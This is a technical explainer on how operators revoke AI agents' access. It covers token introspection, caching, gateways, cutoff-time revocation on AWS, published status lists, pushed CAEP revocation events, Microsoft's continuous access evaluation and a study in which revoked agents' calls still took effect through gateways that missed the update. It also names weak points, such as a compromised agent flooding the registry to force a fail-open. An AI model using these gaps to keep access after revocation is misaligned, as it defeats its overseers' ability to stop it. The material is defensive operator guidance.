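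The database server has to identify itself because an open endpoint would let an attacker submit guesses until one matched a working token. For similar reasons, the authorization server doesn't explain why a token is inactive. It sends the same reply for a revoked token, a token that never existed and a token the database server isn't allowed to ask about. An operator therefore needs the authorization server's logs to confirm that a revocation caused a refusal. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Response for OAuth Token Introspection* (Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov, 2025) adds a signed form of the reply, which the database server can keep as proof of the answer it acted on.

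Each lookup slows the call. The mail agent makes a call every 500 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond lookup within one data centre would hardly matter. If the agent waits for each call to finish, a 100-millisecond lookup on another continent would reduce its rate from 2 calls a second to about 1.7. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) consider this delay acceptable in most cases. Their paper, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, proposes tokens for agents that book travel on a user's behalf, and concludes that revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if the receiver checks it entirely offline.

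Dependence on the authorization server is a bigger drawback than latency, because an outage stops every agent at once rather than gradually as tokens expire. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, during which the mail agent would lose about 5,200 calls.

### What a cached answer costs

Resource servers can reduce the load by caching each answer for a while. Richer permits this but warns that a revoked token will keep working until the cached answer expires.

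For a busy agent, keeping each answer for one minute takes as many requests as renewing one-minute access tokens, and lets the agent make the same 120 calls after revocation. Both methods check with the authorization server at fixed intervals, and the agent can keep working until the next check. When answers are kept, the resource server makes the check instead of the agent, so each service can choose its own interval. A payment system's server could check on every call while a calendar's server keeps answers for five minutes, without the agent's developers having to change how it renews its tokens.

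A large service usually runs many copies of its server, and each may have its own cache. After a revocation, some copies will refuse the mail agent while others still accept it, so an operator can't confirm the revocation from one refused test call. Delays also add up. If the registry takes 5 seconds to copy a change to its replicas and the server keeps answers for 30 seconds, the agent can keep its access for up to 35 seconds, or 70 calls. Pushing each change to the caches can shorten this delay.

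### Putting the check in a gateway

An operator can't make every tool server perform lookups, especially when other companies run them. A gateway moves the check to a place the operator controls. For each call, it queries a policy service to determine whether that agent may take that action.

A policy service can check more than whether a token is active. In an example rule from the Coalition for Secure AI, an agent that processes invoices may make a payment only if it has the right role, it is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70. If the agent starts paying the wrong suppliers, an operator can stop the payments at once by lowering the payment limit to zero. The agent can still read invoices for the people who depend on it.

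The gateway can only stop calls that pass through it. If the database server accepts the mail agent's token directly, a compromised agent or a thief with a copy of the token can skip the gateway. To protect against this, the Coalition advises that gateways should never forward the agent's original token, only a narrower one made for the next service, and that the tools and data systems must enforce access rules too. For the mail agent, the simplest arrangement would be a database that accepts connections only from the gateway.

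### Refusing everything issued before a given time

The registry can also store one cutoff time for each agent, so the operator doesn't have to find every worker's token. Every token already includes its issue time, so a server can reject any token issued before the cutoff. A version number works similarly. The authorization server writes the agent's current version into each new token, and the operator raises the version to invalidate all earlier tokens.

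```
accept(token, call):
    if the signature is wrong or the token has expired:
        refuse
    record = registry[token.agent]
    if token.issued_at < record.cutoff:
        refuse
    if token.version < record.current_version:
        refuse
    otherwise apply the usual permission rules to the call
```

A system needs only one of the two comparisons. A cutoff time is simpler to add because tokens usually carry their issue time already, but it requires clocks that agree. If the authorization server's clock is 20 seconds fast, it stamps a token issued at 10:05:50 as 10:06:10, and a cutoff of 10:06:00 would miss that token. A version number avoids this problem, but the authorization server has to look up the current version whenever it issues a token.

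One small record can invalidate any number of tokens, including copies that the operator doesn't know about. But the operator must also refuse renewal, because a renewed token has a later issue time and the current version, and so passes both comparisons.

### How Amazon Web Services revokes sessions

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, revokes roles using a cutoff time. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. According to the AWS security blog, a role's credentials last one hour by default, and customers can extend this to up to twelve hours. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says these credentials can't be revoked once issued. But AWS checks their permissions at each use, so an operator can make them useless by changing the permissions.

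AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes the procedure:

1. The operator opens the role in the management console and chooses "Revoke active sessions".
2. AWS attaches a policy to the role that denies every action on every resource.
3. A condition limits the policy to credentials issued before a cutoff, which AWS sets about 30 seconds in the future.
4. AWS copies the policy to its data centres around the world, and each one refuses the older credentials once the policy arrives.

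The cutoff is set in the future because the policy takes time to spread. If an agent starts a session 20 seconds after the operator's decision, in a region the policy hasn't reached, the policy will still cover that session once it gets there.

The 30 seconds allow for the delay but don't guarantee that the policy will arrive in time. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that permission changes take time to travel between servers and regions, and that caching can add to the delay, but it gives no upper limit. If the policy takes 30 seconds to arrive, the mail agent can make 60 more calls. Without the policy, it could make up to 7,200 calls in a one-hour session and 86,400 in a twelve-hour one.

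This method stops everyone who is using the role. AWS also lets an operator write a policy that denies only particular sessions, which is better if the operator knows which session is at fault. A time-based policy doesn't affect anyone who takes on the role after the cutoff, so a program that automatically requests new credentials when its old ones fail could be working again within a minute. The operator therefore also has to remove the agent's right to take on the role. Time-based policies also have no effect on long-term access keys, which have no issue time for the condition to test.

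Legitimate users may have trouble regaining access after a revocation. AWS's command-line program stores credentials until they expire and keeps presenting them even after they are refused, unless someone deletes its cache. An agent using it could keep failing for hours after the operator has decided to restore its access.

### Publishing a list of revoked tokens

With a published list, the issuer puts the status of all its tokens in one file. Each resource server downloads a copy and looks up tokens locally, so it doesn't need to send a query for each one. The draft *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a format for such a file in which each token takes up as little as one bit.

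**Assigning positions.** When the issuer creates a token, it gives the token a position in the list, counting from 0. It writes this index and the list's web address into the token. Suppose the mail agent's database token has index 13.

**Setting the bits.** A bit of 0 means that the token is valid, and a bit of 1 means that the issuer has revoked it. The 16 bits in the example, from index 0 to index 15, are:

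1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 1

The issuer has revoked nine tokens, including the one with index 13. (To suspend a token temporarily, the issuer needs a third status, so each token then takes up two bits.)

The bits are packed into bytes of eight, with the lowest index at the right-hand end of each byte. The first eight bits become 10111001, or B9 in hexadecimal, and the other eight become 10100011, or A3. To find index 13, a server divides 13 by 8, which gives 1 with a remainder of 5. Bytes and bits are both counted from 0, so the server looks in the second byte (A3) and reads the sixth bit from the right. That bit is 1, so the server refuses the mail agent's token.

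The issuer compresses the bytes with DEFLATE, a standard method. These 2 bytes grow to 10 because the compressed format has a fixed overhead, but long lists with few revocations shrink a great deal.

The issuer puts the compressed list into a separate signed token, along with the list's address, the time of signing and two time limits. `ttl` is how long a server may keep its copy before it should fetch another, and `exp` is the time after which no server may rely on the list.

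The database server first runs the usual checks on the agent's token, including its expiry time. It then fetches the list or uses its stored copy, checks the list's signature and time limits, and reads the bit at the token's index. If the index lies beyond the end of the list, the server must refuse the token.

A list of one million tokens at one bit each takes up 125,000 bytes (1,000,000 / 8), or 125 kB, before compression. Looker and colleagues compare the compressed size with that of a list containing a 128-bit identifier for each revoked token. For one million tokens, they give these sizes:

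| Share of tokens revoked | Status list | List of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 442 B | 1.6 KB |
| 1% | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
| 10% | 67.6 KB | 1.5 MB |
| 50% | 122.1 KB | 7.6 MB |

Downloading the 1% list every 30 seconds would use about 39 MB a day per server, which is very little for a data centre. The issuer also doesn't learn which token a server is checking. Because the list is signed, another company can distribute it for the issuer but can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

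Short-lived tokens make the lists grow faster, because each new token needs its own index. If 10,000 agents each renew a ten-minute token all day, they use 1.44 million indexes. The growth is manageable because the issuer can stop publishing a list once every token on it has expired, but the lists suit tokens that last hours better than tokens that last minutes.

The format is nearly a standard. In November 2026, revision 21 of the draft by Looker and colleagues was undergoing its first edit by the RFC Editor, which prepares internet standards for publication.

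### How long an old list can mislead

The draft's sample list has a `ttl` of 43,200 seconds (12 hours). If the database server downloads the list just before the operator revokes the mail agent at 10:06, it doesn't need to fetch another copy until just before 22:06. The agent could make up to 86,400 calls in that time.

This assumes that the agent has an unexpired token throughout. Expiry takes precedence over the list, so a ten-minute token stops working after ten minutes even if the server's copy still shows it as valid. An agent can keep access for the full 12 hours only if its token lasts that long or its authorization server keeps renewing its tokens. Renewed tokens also pass the check, because issuers normally mark unused positions on the list as valid in advance. If the authorization server refuses renewal, a list with a 12-hour `ttl` does not stop the mail agent any sooner than expiry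 does. To be useful with ten-minute tokens, the list needs a `ttl` well under ten minutes. A `ttl` of 30 seconds would reduce the maximum to 60 calls.

The delay can also be twice the `ttl`. Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every 12 hours, and the operator revokes the agent just after one comes out. The revocation appears in the next list 12 hours later, but a server that fetched the old list shortly before then may keep it for another 12 hours. Looker and colleagues let servers count the `ttl` from the time of signing instead, which avoids the second delay. But they recommend counting from the download for ordinary use, so that servers don't all fetch the new list at the same time. For agents, it is better to publish a new list as soon as anyone revokes a token.

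The sample `exp` is 7,000 days (about 19 years) after signing. It is only an illustration, but copying it into a real system would be dangerous because a server that can't download a new list might keep using its old one until `exp`. An attacker who blocks the download could then keep a revoked agent working for years.

Clawdentity, a small open project, already uses a published list for agents. Its *Revocation Model* describes a registry that signs a list of revoked identities and proxies in front of each agent that refresh their copies every 300 seconds by default. At the mail agent's pace, that allows up to 600 calls after a revocation. Each proxy's operator also chooses whether a proxy with an out-of-date copy accepts all agents that aren't on the old list or refuses every agent.

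### What web certificates taught about failing open

When a server can't check whether a token is still valid, it can fail open and accept the call, or fail closed and refuse it. Web browsers have had the same two options for decades when they can't check whether a website's certificate has been revoked. A website uses the certificate to prove its identity, and the certificate authority that issued it may need to revoke it if someone steals the site's private key.

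Browsers first relied on published lists of revoked certificates, which Looker and colleagues note did not scale well. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the list with a real-time query about a single certificate, much as introspection does for tokens. These queries revealed to a third party which website the user was visiting. With a later method called stapling, the website fetches a signed response and passes it to the browser, which protects privacy but makes the response less up to date.

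The most serious weakness was that browsers usually failed open, meaning that they accepted a certificate if the authority did not answer. They did this because a fault at one authority would otherwise have made thousands of websites unreachable. But an attacker generally has to intercept the victim's connection to exploit a stolen certificate, and can then also block the OCSP request, so the check failed in the attacks where it was most needed.

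The industry has increasingly turned to shorter certificate lifetimes, which don't depend on a request that an attacker could block. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Like short-lived access tokens, these certificates must be renewed more often.

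The same solution isn't enough for agents, because they act too quickly. In 47 days the mail agent could make more than eight million calls, and even a ten-minute token allows 1,200. But unlike browser makers, a company running agents may have only a few dozen gateways and resource servers, all under its control, so it can require them to fail closed and can measure the disruption. The privacy problem is also smaller inside one company, but it returns when an agent works across several, because the issuer would learn from a live lookup each time the agent used its token at a bank.

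### Choosing what happens when the registry is down

The Coalition for Secure AI requires gateways to fail closed for highly capable agents. It also asks operators to plan what the agent will do next, such as stopping or getting a person's approval for each action. Failing closed seems right for any agent that can move money or change records, because if a gateway fails open, an attacker can undo a revocation by making the registry unavailable. A compromised agent might do this itself by flooding the registry with requests.

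The argument for failing open is that if a gateway refuses every call during a registry outage, a fault in one service halts the whole company. Most outages are accidents, and most agents are doing nothing wrong when they happen. A gateway doesn't have to treat every action the same way, however. During an outage, it could let the mail agent read messages but refuse its changes to the customer database. The agent could still misuse what it reads, so allowing reads is only suitable where the data isn't sensitive.

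Another option is to accept the last known status for a limited time and then fail closed. A published list's two time limits can enforce this. Suppose the issuer signs a new list every 30 seconds, with a `ttl` of 30 seconds and an `exp` 150 seconds after signing, and the servers count both from the time of signing. Agents can then keep working through a two-minute outage. An attacker who blocks the download can keep a revoked agent going for at most 150 seconds, or 300 calls at the mail agent's pace. For most agents, this is better than failing open without a limit or stopping at the first missed update.

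### When the central check itself breaks

Google had a large failure of this kind on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full incident report. A system called Service Control checks every outside request to Google's cloud services against policies and usage limits. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a check to it that contained a fault no test had triggered. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone entered a policy with blank fields. The database copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

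Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had a switch for turning off the faulty check, but they didn't finish applying it everywhere until about 40 minutes after the incident began. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in the largest regions, because all the restarting programs contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. Some customers couldn't see what was happening because their monitoring also ran on Google's cloud.

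Google promised to make Service Control fail open and to spread such data gradually, so that engineers can catch errors before they reach every region. Both changes make sense for usage limits, where letting some customers exceed their quota for an hour does little harm. They would be dangerous for revocation, because failing open would let revoked agents back in and gradual distribution would let them keep their access longer in some regions.

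Keeping revocation data very simple and separate from other policies is safer. A list of bits can't contain a blank field, and a server can reject a damaged list and keep using the previous one until it expires. The operator can then send out revocations in seconds and more complicated policy changes slowly. A change that revokes thousands of agents at once should still need a second person's confirmation, because a mistake would spread just as quickly.

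According to AWS's resilience guidance, one central system in Northern Virginia receives all permission changes for AWS's commercial regions, and each region checks requests against its own read-only copy of the permissions. If a region loses contact with Virginia, it keeps accepting and refusing requests based on its last copy.

This keeps customers' programs running, but it can do the same for a rogue agent, because the operator's revocation may not get through. In a partial failure of this type at AWS in December 2023, changes to permissions were slow to take effect while existing permissions worked as usual, according to company notices reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). That was a minor inconvenience for most customers, but an operator trying to stop an agent could not have relied on the revocation taking effect promptly.

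Such a delay could last for hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 incident in Northern Virginia that lasted more than 14 hours. If a failure stopped permission changes for that long, an agent with a 12-hour session could keep working until the session expired. An operator should therefore also be able to stop an agent without relying on the registry, such as by blocking its network connection.

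### Who may change the registry

A registry that can stop every agent is an attractive target because an attacker who can write to it could shut down a company's agents or restore a compromised agent that the operator has just revoked. The second attack is harder to notice because everything appears to be working.

Signing protects a published list from changes after it leaves the issuer. An attacker who takes over the server that distributes the list can't mark the mail agent as valid again without the signing key, but they can keep serving an older list until its `exp` time. With live lookups, the authorization server's records and its connection to the resource servers need protection instead. Outsiders can also use published lists to estimate how many tokens a company issues and how often it revokes them. Looker and colleagues suggest assigning indexes at random and adding decoy entries.

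The right to revoke access should be separate from the right to grant it. In AWS, revoking a role's sessions requires the PutRolePolicy permission, because the revocation is a new policy on the role. But the same permission also allows adding policies that give the role more access. An operator who wants many people on call to be able to stop an agent should therefore give them a tool that can add only the denial. Restoring access can be slower and need a second person's approval, since a few minutes' delay does much less harm than it would when revoking access. The agent must not be able to write to the registry. The mail agent could gain that ability by accident if its database account also covered the registry's tables.

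When an agent works across organisations, its owner and the services it uses should each have some control over its access. In Clawdentity's system, only the agent's owner or an administrator can revoke its identity for everyone. The operator of a receiving service can block the agent immediately, but only at that service. In an incident, the project recommends that the operator block the agent first, without waiting for anyone's permission, and that the owner then revoke it at the registry. Other services stop accepting the agent as they refresh their lists.

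## Pushed revocation events and proof that they took effect

Live lookups make every call wait for the authorization server, and a published list delays each revocation until the next download. An authorization server can avoid both delays by sending each revocation to the gateways and resource servers as soon as it happens. They store it and check calls against their own copy. If the message takes one second to arrive, the mail agent gets two more calls through.

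The main weakness of pushed revocation events is that a lost message is hard to notice. A gateway that never receives the message keeps accepting the agent's calls, even though the operator's screen may show the agent as revoked. Operators who rely on pushed events therefore need evidence that every gateway has applied them.

### Subscribing to another service's events

Two specifications cover most of this. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) defines how one service subscribes to security events from another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific events, including the end of a session. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications on 16 September.

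*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) calls the sender of events the transmitter and the recipient the receiver. For the mail agent, the authorization server is the transmitter. The receiver could be the customer database's server, or a service that passes events on to several gateways. An event can concern a person or a program, so the framework covers agents.

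The receiver sets up the subscription:

1. It reads the transmitter's configuration, which lists the addresses to use and the delivery methods on offer.
2. It asks for a stream and names the event types it wants. It can choose between push and poll, and the transmitter assumes poll if it doesn't.
3. The transmitter replies with the event types it will actually send, which may be fewer than the receiver requested.
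4. The receiver adds the subjects it wants to hear about, such as the mail agent, unless the transmitter includes all subjects by default.

A receiver can complete all four steps and still never be notified about the mail agent. The transmitter may have left session-revoked events out of its reply, and the receiver may not have checked. The transmitter may also accept a request to add a subject and then send no events about it. The specification allows this partly because a refusal could reveal who has an account. It forbids receivers to assume that a success reply means events will follow.

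### One event, from revocation to refusal

Suppose the operator revokes the mail agent's session at 10:06. The authorization server creates a security event token, a message in the same signed format as many access tokens. Its main fields are:

| Field | Content for the mail agent |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The authorization server, as issuer |
| `aud` | The customer database's server, as intended receiver |
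| `jti` | A unique identifier for this event |
| `txn` | An identifier shared by all events with the same cause |
| `sub_id` | The office worker's sessions through the mail agent |
| `events` | "session-revoked", with the time of revocation, 10:06:00 |
| `iat` | The time the server issued the event, 10:06:01 |

The gap between the two times is how long the transmitter took to react. In a sample event in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), the gap is 168 seconds. The figures are illustrative, but in that time the mail agent could make 336 calls before the transmitter sent the message. Logging the gap at the receiver can reveal a slow transmitter.

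With push delivery, described by Backman, Jones and colleagues, in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, the event then goes through these steps:

1. The authorization server sends the event to the database server over an encrypted connection.
2. The database server checks that it can read the event, that the event is authentic and meant for it, and that it accepts events from this issuer and this sender.
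3. It stores the event.
4. It replies with the status code 202, which means "accepted".
5. It finds the sessions that match the event and refuses their calls from then on.

The database server acknowledges the revocation event before it starts refusing the agent's requests. Backman and colleagues recommend this order so that the sender doesn't have to wait, and they warn receivers not to rely on getting an event again once they have acknowledged it. If the database server crashes just after replying and doesn't process the stored event when it restarts, the authorization server will have a record of successful delivery even though the agent still has access.

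If no reply arrives, the standard lets the implementer choose whether the sender tries again, assumes success or sets the event aside for a person to examine. For revocations, trying again is best, because revoking the same session twice does no harm.

A receiver behind a firewall may be unable to accept incoming connections, so it has to request events instead. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, also by Backman, Jones and colleagues, describes how the transmitter can hold a request open until it has an event to return. This can be nearly as fast as push. If the receiver instead sends a brief request every 30 seconds, the mail agent may complete 60 more calls before the revocation event arrives.

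The receiver acknowledges each event by its identifier in a later request. Here too, the standard recommends acknowledging an event before acting on it. The only errors a receiver may report in the acknowledgement are failures to read or validate the event, so it can't use the acknowledgement to report that it later failed to update its gateways. The transmitter may discard events if the receiver takes too long to collect them.

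### Keeping the stream working

Revocations are rare, so a stream that has been quiet for a week may be healthy or broken. To find out, a receiver can request a verification event, a test message containing a value the receiver chose. If the message arrives with the right value, the connection and the signature check both work. The test doesn't reach the gateways behind the receiver.

A transmitter can also pause or disable a stream, and must notify the receiver when it does. Tulshibagwale and colleagues say the transmitter should hold events while a stream is paused, but allow it to drop some. The transmitter does not hold any events while a stream is disabled.

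A transmitter may pause, disable or delete a stream if the receiver has been inactive for a set time. Accepting pushed events doesn't count as activity, so a receiver that uses push has to call the transmitter's management interface within that time. Requesting a verification event counts as such a call, so a daily request can both test the stream and keep it open if the timeout is longer than a day. After any interruption, the receiver should look up the current status of every agent, because it may have missed a revocation.

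### What the receiver does with an event

Neither delivery standard obliges a receiver to revoke anything. Backman and colleagues state that events "are not commands" and that receivers may ignore those that don't interest them. SSF lets each deployment treat an event either as information or as something the receiver must enforce. A company that depends on another organisation to cut off its agent should therefore get that organisation's commitment to do so in writing.

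The receiver also has to work out which sessions an event covers. An event can identify a single session, or it can list details such as the user, device and application and cover every session that matches all of them. The mail agent's event lists the office worker and the application, so it ends the agent's sessions but not the worker's own.

If the database server doesn't record which application opened each session, it can't tell the agent's sessions from the worker's. The transmitter can mark the application field as critical, but a receiver that can't process a critical field must discard the whole event, so the agent keeps its access. If the field isn't critical, the receiver processes the rest of the event and may sign the worker out as well. When an agent is doing damage, signing out the worker too is better than leaving the agent with access.

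CAEP also has events for smaller changes. One reports a change in a token's contents, such as a role becoming read-only, so an operator could stop the mail agent from writing addresses but let it keep reading. Another reports that a new session has started, which could help an operator list the places where an agent is signed in.

Some products may not support these extras. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), which sets minimum requirements for compatible products, covers only three events: a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in whether a device meets company policy. Members were to vote between 26 September and 10 October 2026 on making the profile final, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

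### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft uses pushed revocation in some of its own services, as an exception to its general rule that access tokens can't be revoked. In Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, the token issuer can signal a service such as Exchange or Teams to stop accepting a user's tokens. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to spread. The mail agent could make 1,800 calls in that time, compared with at most 1,200 if the operator refused renewal and let a ten-minute token expire.

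Microsoft's tokens also last much longer than ten minutes. Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* reports that access tokens last up to 28 hours in sessions that support continuous access evaluation, and one hour by default for other clients. If the revocation event never arrives, an agent with a new 28-hour token could make about 200,000 calls before the token expires.

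Coverage of programs with their own identities is narrow. Microsoft calls such an identity a workload identity, and the account behind it is usually a service principal. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data such as mail and files in Microsoft 365. It supports the service principals of a customer's line-of-business applications, but not managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft manages for the customer. Three events trigger revocation: the service principal is disabled, it is deleted, or Microsoft finds that it is at high risk.

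If the mail agent has its own service principal and reads mail through Graph, disabling that principal should stop it from reading mail. The customer database would not receive the revocation event, and the company can't connect the database to receive such events. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) reports that Microsoft offers no public interface for registering a customer's own resource server.

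Revoking an agent that acts with the worker's permission depends on user events instead. Graslie lists these as disabling or deleting the account, changing its password, turning on multi-factor authentication, revoking all of the user's refresh tokens, and a high-risk finding. Most of these would also disrupt the worker's own access.

There are few independent measurements of the delay. Insinuator's testers had to infer what was happening from token contents and how services responded after an event. They cite Fabian Bader, who timed revocation on Graph in 15 scenarios, but he ran only one series of measurements, which can't show how much the delay varies.

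In *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, Michev deleted the service principal of Graph Explorer, a tool for trying out Graph, but requests still worked for up to 24 hours after the token was issued. Blocking the user did eventually end access. Michev initially guessed that continuous access evaluation required a different licence. Graph Explorer may also have been outside the supported group, because it is Microsoft's own application and not a customer's.

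Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses a Microsoft community post from August 2026 with a title offering "instant revocation" for service principals. An operator should time a revocation on the company's own account before relying on it to be instant, given Microsoft's 15-minute warning and Michev's result.

### Asking another server to revoke everything

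A CAEP event reports a revocation that has already happened. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an outside party to request one. For example, a security tool that detects strange activity could send the authorization server a request naming a user. The server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new tokens. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but it may report success without doing so.

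The success reply, status code 204, means only that the server has accepted the request and begun work. A caller that needs to know when the work is finished may be able to get a CAEP session-revoked event, if both sides support it. That event covers only the authorization server's actions. Liu and colleagues point out that it requires no confirmation from the gateways, so a database server that checks only signatures could still be accepting the agent's calls.

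The request is too broad for most problems with a single agent. Because it specifies a user, stopping the mail agent this way would also end the worker's access to every other application that gets tokens from the same server. That makes sense if someone has taken over the worker's account. Its breadth also makes the request useful to an attacker who wants to lock people out, so Parecki recommends giving the caller a credential that works only for this request.

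Operators can't assume that an authorization server supports this request. Parecki's document was an individual proposal with no formal standing in the internet standards process, and it expired in August 2026.

### Six stages of a revocation

The 202 from a receiver and the 204 from an authorization server can both be accurate while the agent is still working. Liu and colleagues distinguish six stages:

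| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The transmitter has put a signed event in a lasting queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and issued a receipt |
| C5 | No effect from the revoked permission has occurred through any gateway during a set period |

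They define completion as follows, where *e* is the revoked permission and *W* is the period of observation:

complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*), and for every gateway *g*, both C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

Stages C1 to C3 don't appear in the definition. They help an engineer find where a revocation got stuck, but they can't show that it worked.

A gateway's receipt identifies the gateway, the permission and the event, and gives the time the gateway applied the refusal. Evidence for C5, such as new rows in the customer database, has to come from the tools themselves, because a faulty gateway could report a refusal and still forward the call.

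The definition of a complete revocation deliberately covers only a fixed list of gateways, a fixed set of calls and a finite period. If the operator forgets to list a gateway, the revocation can count as complete while the agent keeps using that gateway.

### Why receipt can't settle the matter

Liu and colleagues prove that no method using only evidence from C0 to C3 can reliably determine whether a revocation is complete. For example, in each of two revocations of the mail agent, the authorization server could record the decision, send the event and get an acknowledgement, and the receiver could store the event.

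In one case, the receiver then updates all its gateways, and they refuse every call. In the other, the connection to one gateway fails, and the agent changes another address through that gateway. The evidence up to C3 is identical, so any method that uses only that evidence must give the same result in both cases. A result of "complete" is wrong for the failed case, while a result of "not complete" means the method can never confirm a revocation that worked.

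The proof assumes that gateways keep accepting calls when they receive no updates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger assumptions about timing or failing closed would change the result. Suppose every gateway refuses all calls once its revocation data is more than 30 seconds old. The operator can then wait 30 seconds after the issuer's record takes effect and conclude that each gateway has either received the revocation or stopped accepting calls. This is a good reason to build gateways that way, but the conclusion holds only if every gateway follows the rule, which the operator needs to test.

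### The sixteen-host experiment

Liu and colleagues then reproduced the failure with running software. They rented 16 machines from AWS in one region. Eight ran gateways, and the others ran Keycloak (a widely used open-source authorization server), its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, the program that made the calls, and a controller that created faults. Receivers A and B were each responsible for four gateways.

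The workload was a fixed set of 225 calls, 112 to the file service and 113 to the database service. The researchers spread them evenly over the gateways, so 113 went through receiver A's four gateways and 112 through receiver B's. Each call that got through created a file or a database row, and the researchers counted these at the two services.

Each of the 30 blocks had three phases:

- **Normal delivery.** The program ended a real Keycloak session, which sent a signed CAEP event to both receivers. It then waited for the gateways to update and made all 225 calls.
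- **Fault.** The program did the same, but a network rule on receiver B's machine blocked its connection to its gateways. Receiver B could still receive events, and the gateways could still receive calls.
- **Recovery.** The controller removed the rule. Once receiver B had updated its gateways, the program made the 225 calls again.

Normal delivery came first in half of the blocks and the fault in the other half, with recovery always after the fault. The researchers ran all 30 blocks on one set of machines, then again on a separate set. The totals for each run were the same:

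| Phase | Calls in 30 blocks | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 6,750 | 0 |
| Fault | 6,750 | 3,360 |
| Recovery | 6,750 | 0 |

In each fault phase, receiver B replied with 202 and stored the event, and 112 of the 225 calls took effect. Keycloak's record showed no problem. The recovery phase rules out permanent damage to the gateways as the cause.

The experiment's layout determined in advance that 112 calls, or 49.78%, would take effect. If receiver B had been responsible for only one gateway, about 28 calls would have taken effect. The result therefore shows what happens when a receiver loses contact with its gateways, but not how often this happens in practice. The 60 matching blocks don't make the percentage more general, because nothing in the setup would make it vary.

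The researchers used their own receivers, gateways and program for matching Keycloak sessions to agents' permissions, which limits what the experiment shows about commercial products. But the basic design, in which a receiver acknowledges an event and then passes it on, follows the delivery standards, so the same failure is possible wherever operators use that design.

If four of eight gateways hadn't received the revocation, the mail agent would get about one call a second through, or up to 600 before its ten-minute token expired. More would succeed if its program retried refused calls, because a retry might reach one of those four gateways. The operator would see a steady flow of refusals and might conclude that the revocation had worked.

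Polling wouldn't necessarily repair this. In a separate test, a receiver that used polling updated its gateway correctly after one request. But once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed event, Keycloak treats the event as delivered and has nothing left for the receiver to collect. Something else has to trigger the repair, such as a missing receipt from a gateway.

### A second policy engine and a live agent

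To check that the result didn't depend on their own gateway code, the researchers repeated the test with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program that decides whether to allow requests. One copy controlled access to the file service and another to the database. After the receiver had stored the revocation, the researchers cut off updates to the file service's copy. All 112 file calls still took effect, while the other copy refused all 113 database calls. As before, 112 is just the number of calls that depended on the disconnected copy. Everything ran on one machine, so this was a check on the software and not a second large trial.

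These tests replayed fixed calls, whereas a real agent reacts to a refusal, so the researchers also tested an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that agents perform through Model Context Protocol tools. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and attempted ten tasks twice under each of three conditions: no revocation, normal revocation, and revocation that reached the receivers but not the gateway in use. In the revocation runs, the researchers paused the agent after its first tool call, ended its Keycloak session, waited for both receivers to verify the event, and let the agent continue.

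With normal revocation, the agent made 31 further calls across 17 of the 20 runs and none in the other three. The gateways refused all 31, and nothing changed at the tools. When the revocation didn't reach the gateway, the agent made 344 further calls across 18 runs, and all of them got through. They produced 145 effects, 66 in files and 79 in the database.

These totals don't measure how many calls the revocation prevented, because an agent that is refused soon gives up (here after about two calls per run), while one whose calls succeed keeps going. The agent also succeeded in only 4 of the 60 runs. The experiment does show that a missed update can lead to real changes when a model chooses the calls, which the replayed calls could not show.

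### Two hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues hoped that a better delivery method would close the gap with modest overhead. They simulated 1,000 gateways that received pushed events, could get missed events from one another, and could read a log. With 20% of gateways cut off from the issuer, gateways accepted an average of 0.9 calls after revocation, compared with 50.5 when they only checked a log every 10 seconds. The combined method used 8.0 messages per gateway, just under the limit of 8.1 the researchers had set in advance.

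With 50% of gateways cut off, the combined method accepted 1.7 unauthorised calls per gateway but needed 9.5 messages, so it failed the test. Most operators would probably accept the extra messages, since checking the log already took 6.0 per gateway and sending 3.5 more prevented about 49 unauthorised calls. A more serious limitation is that the simulation left the repair route working when the direct route failed, whereas both could fail together in a real outage.

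The researchers also expected a risk-based schedule to reduce harm and unauthorised effects by at least 30% compared with a uniform one. In 204 runs of benchmark tasks, the risk-based schedule did slightly worse on both measures, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This work therefore gives operators no reason to send revocations to some gateways before others.

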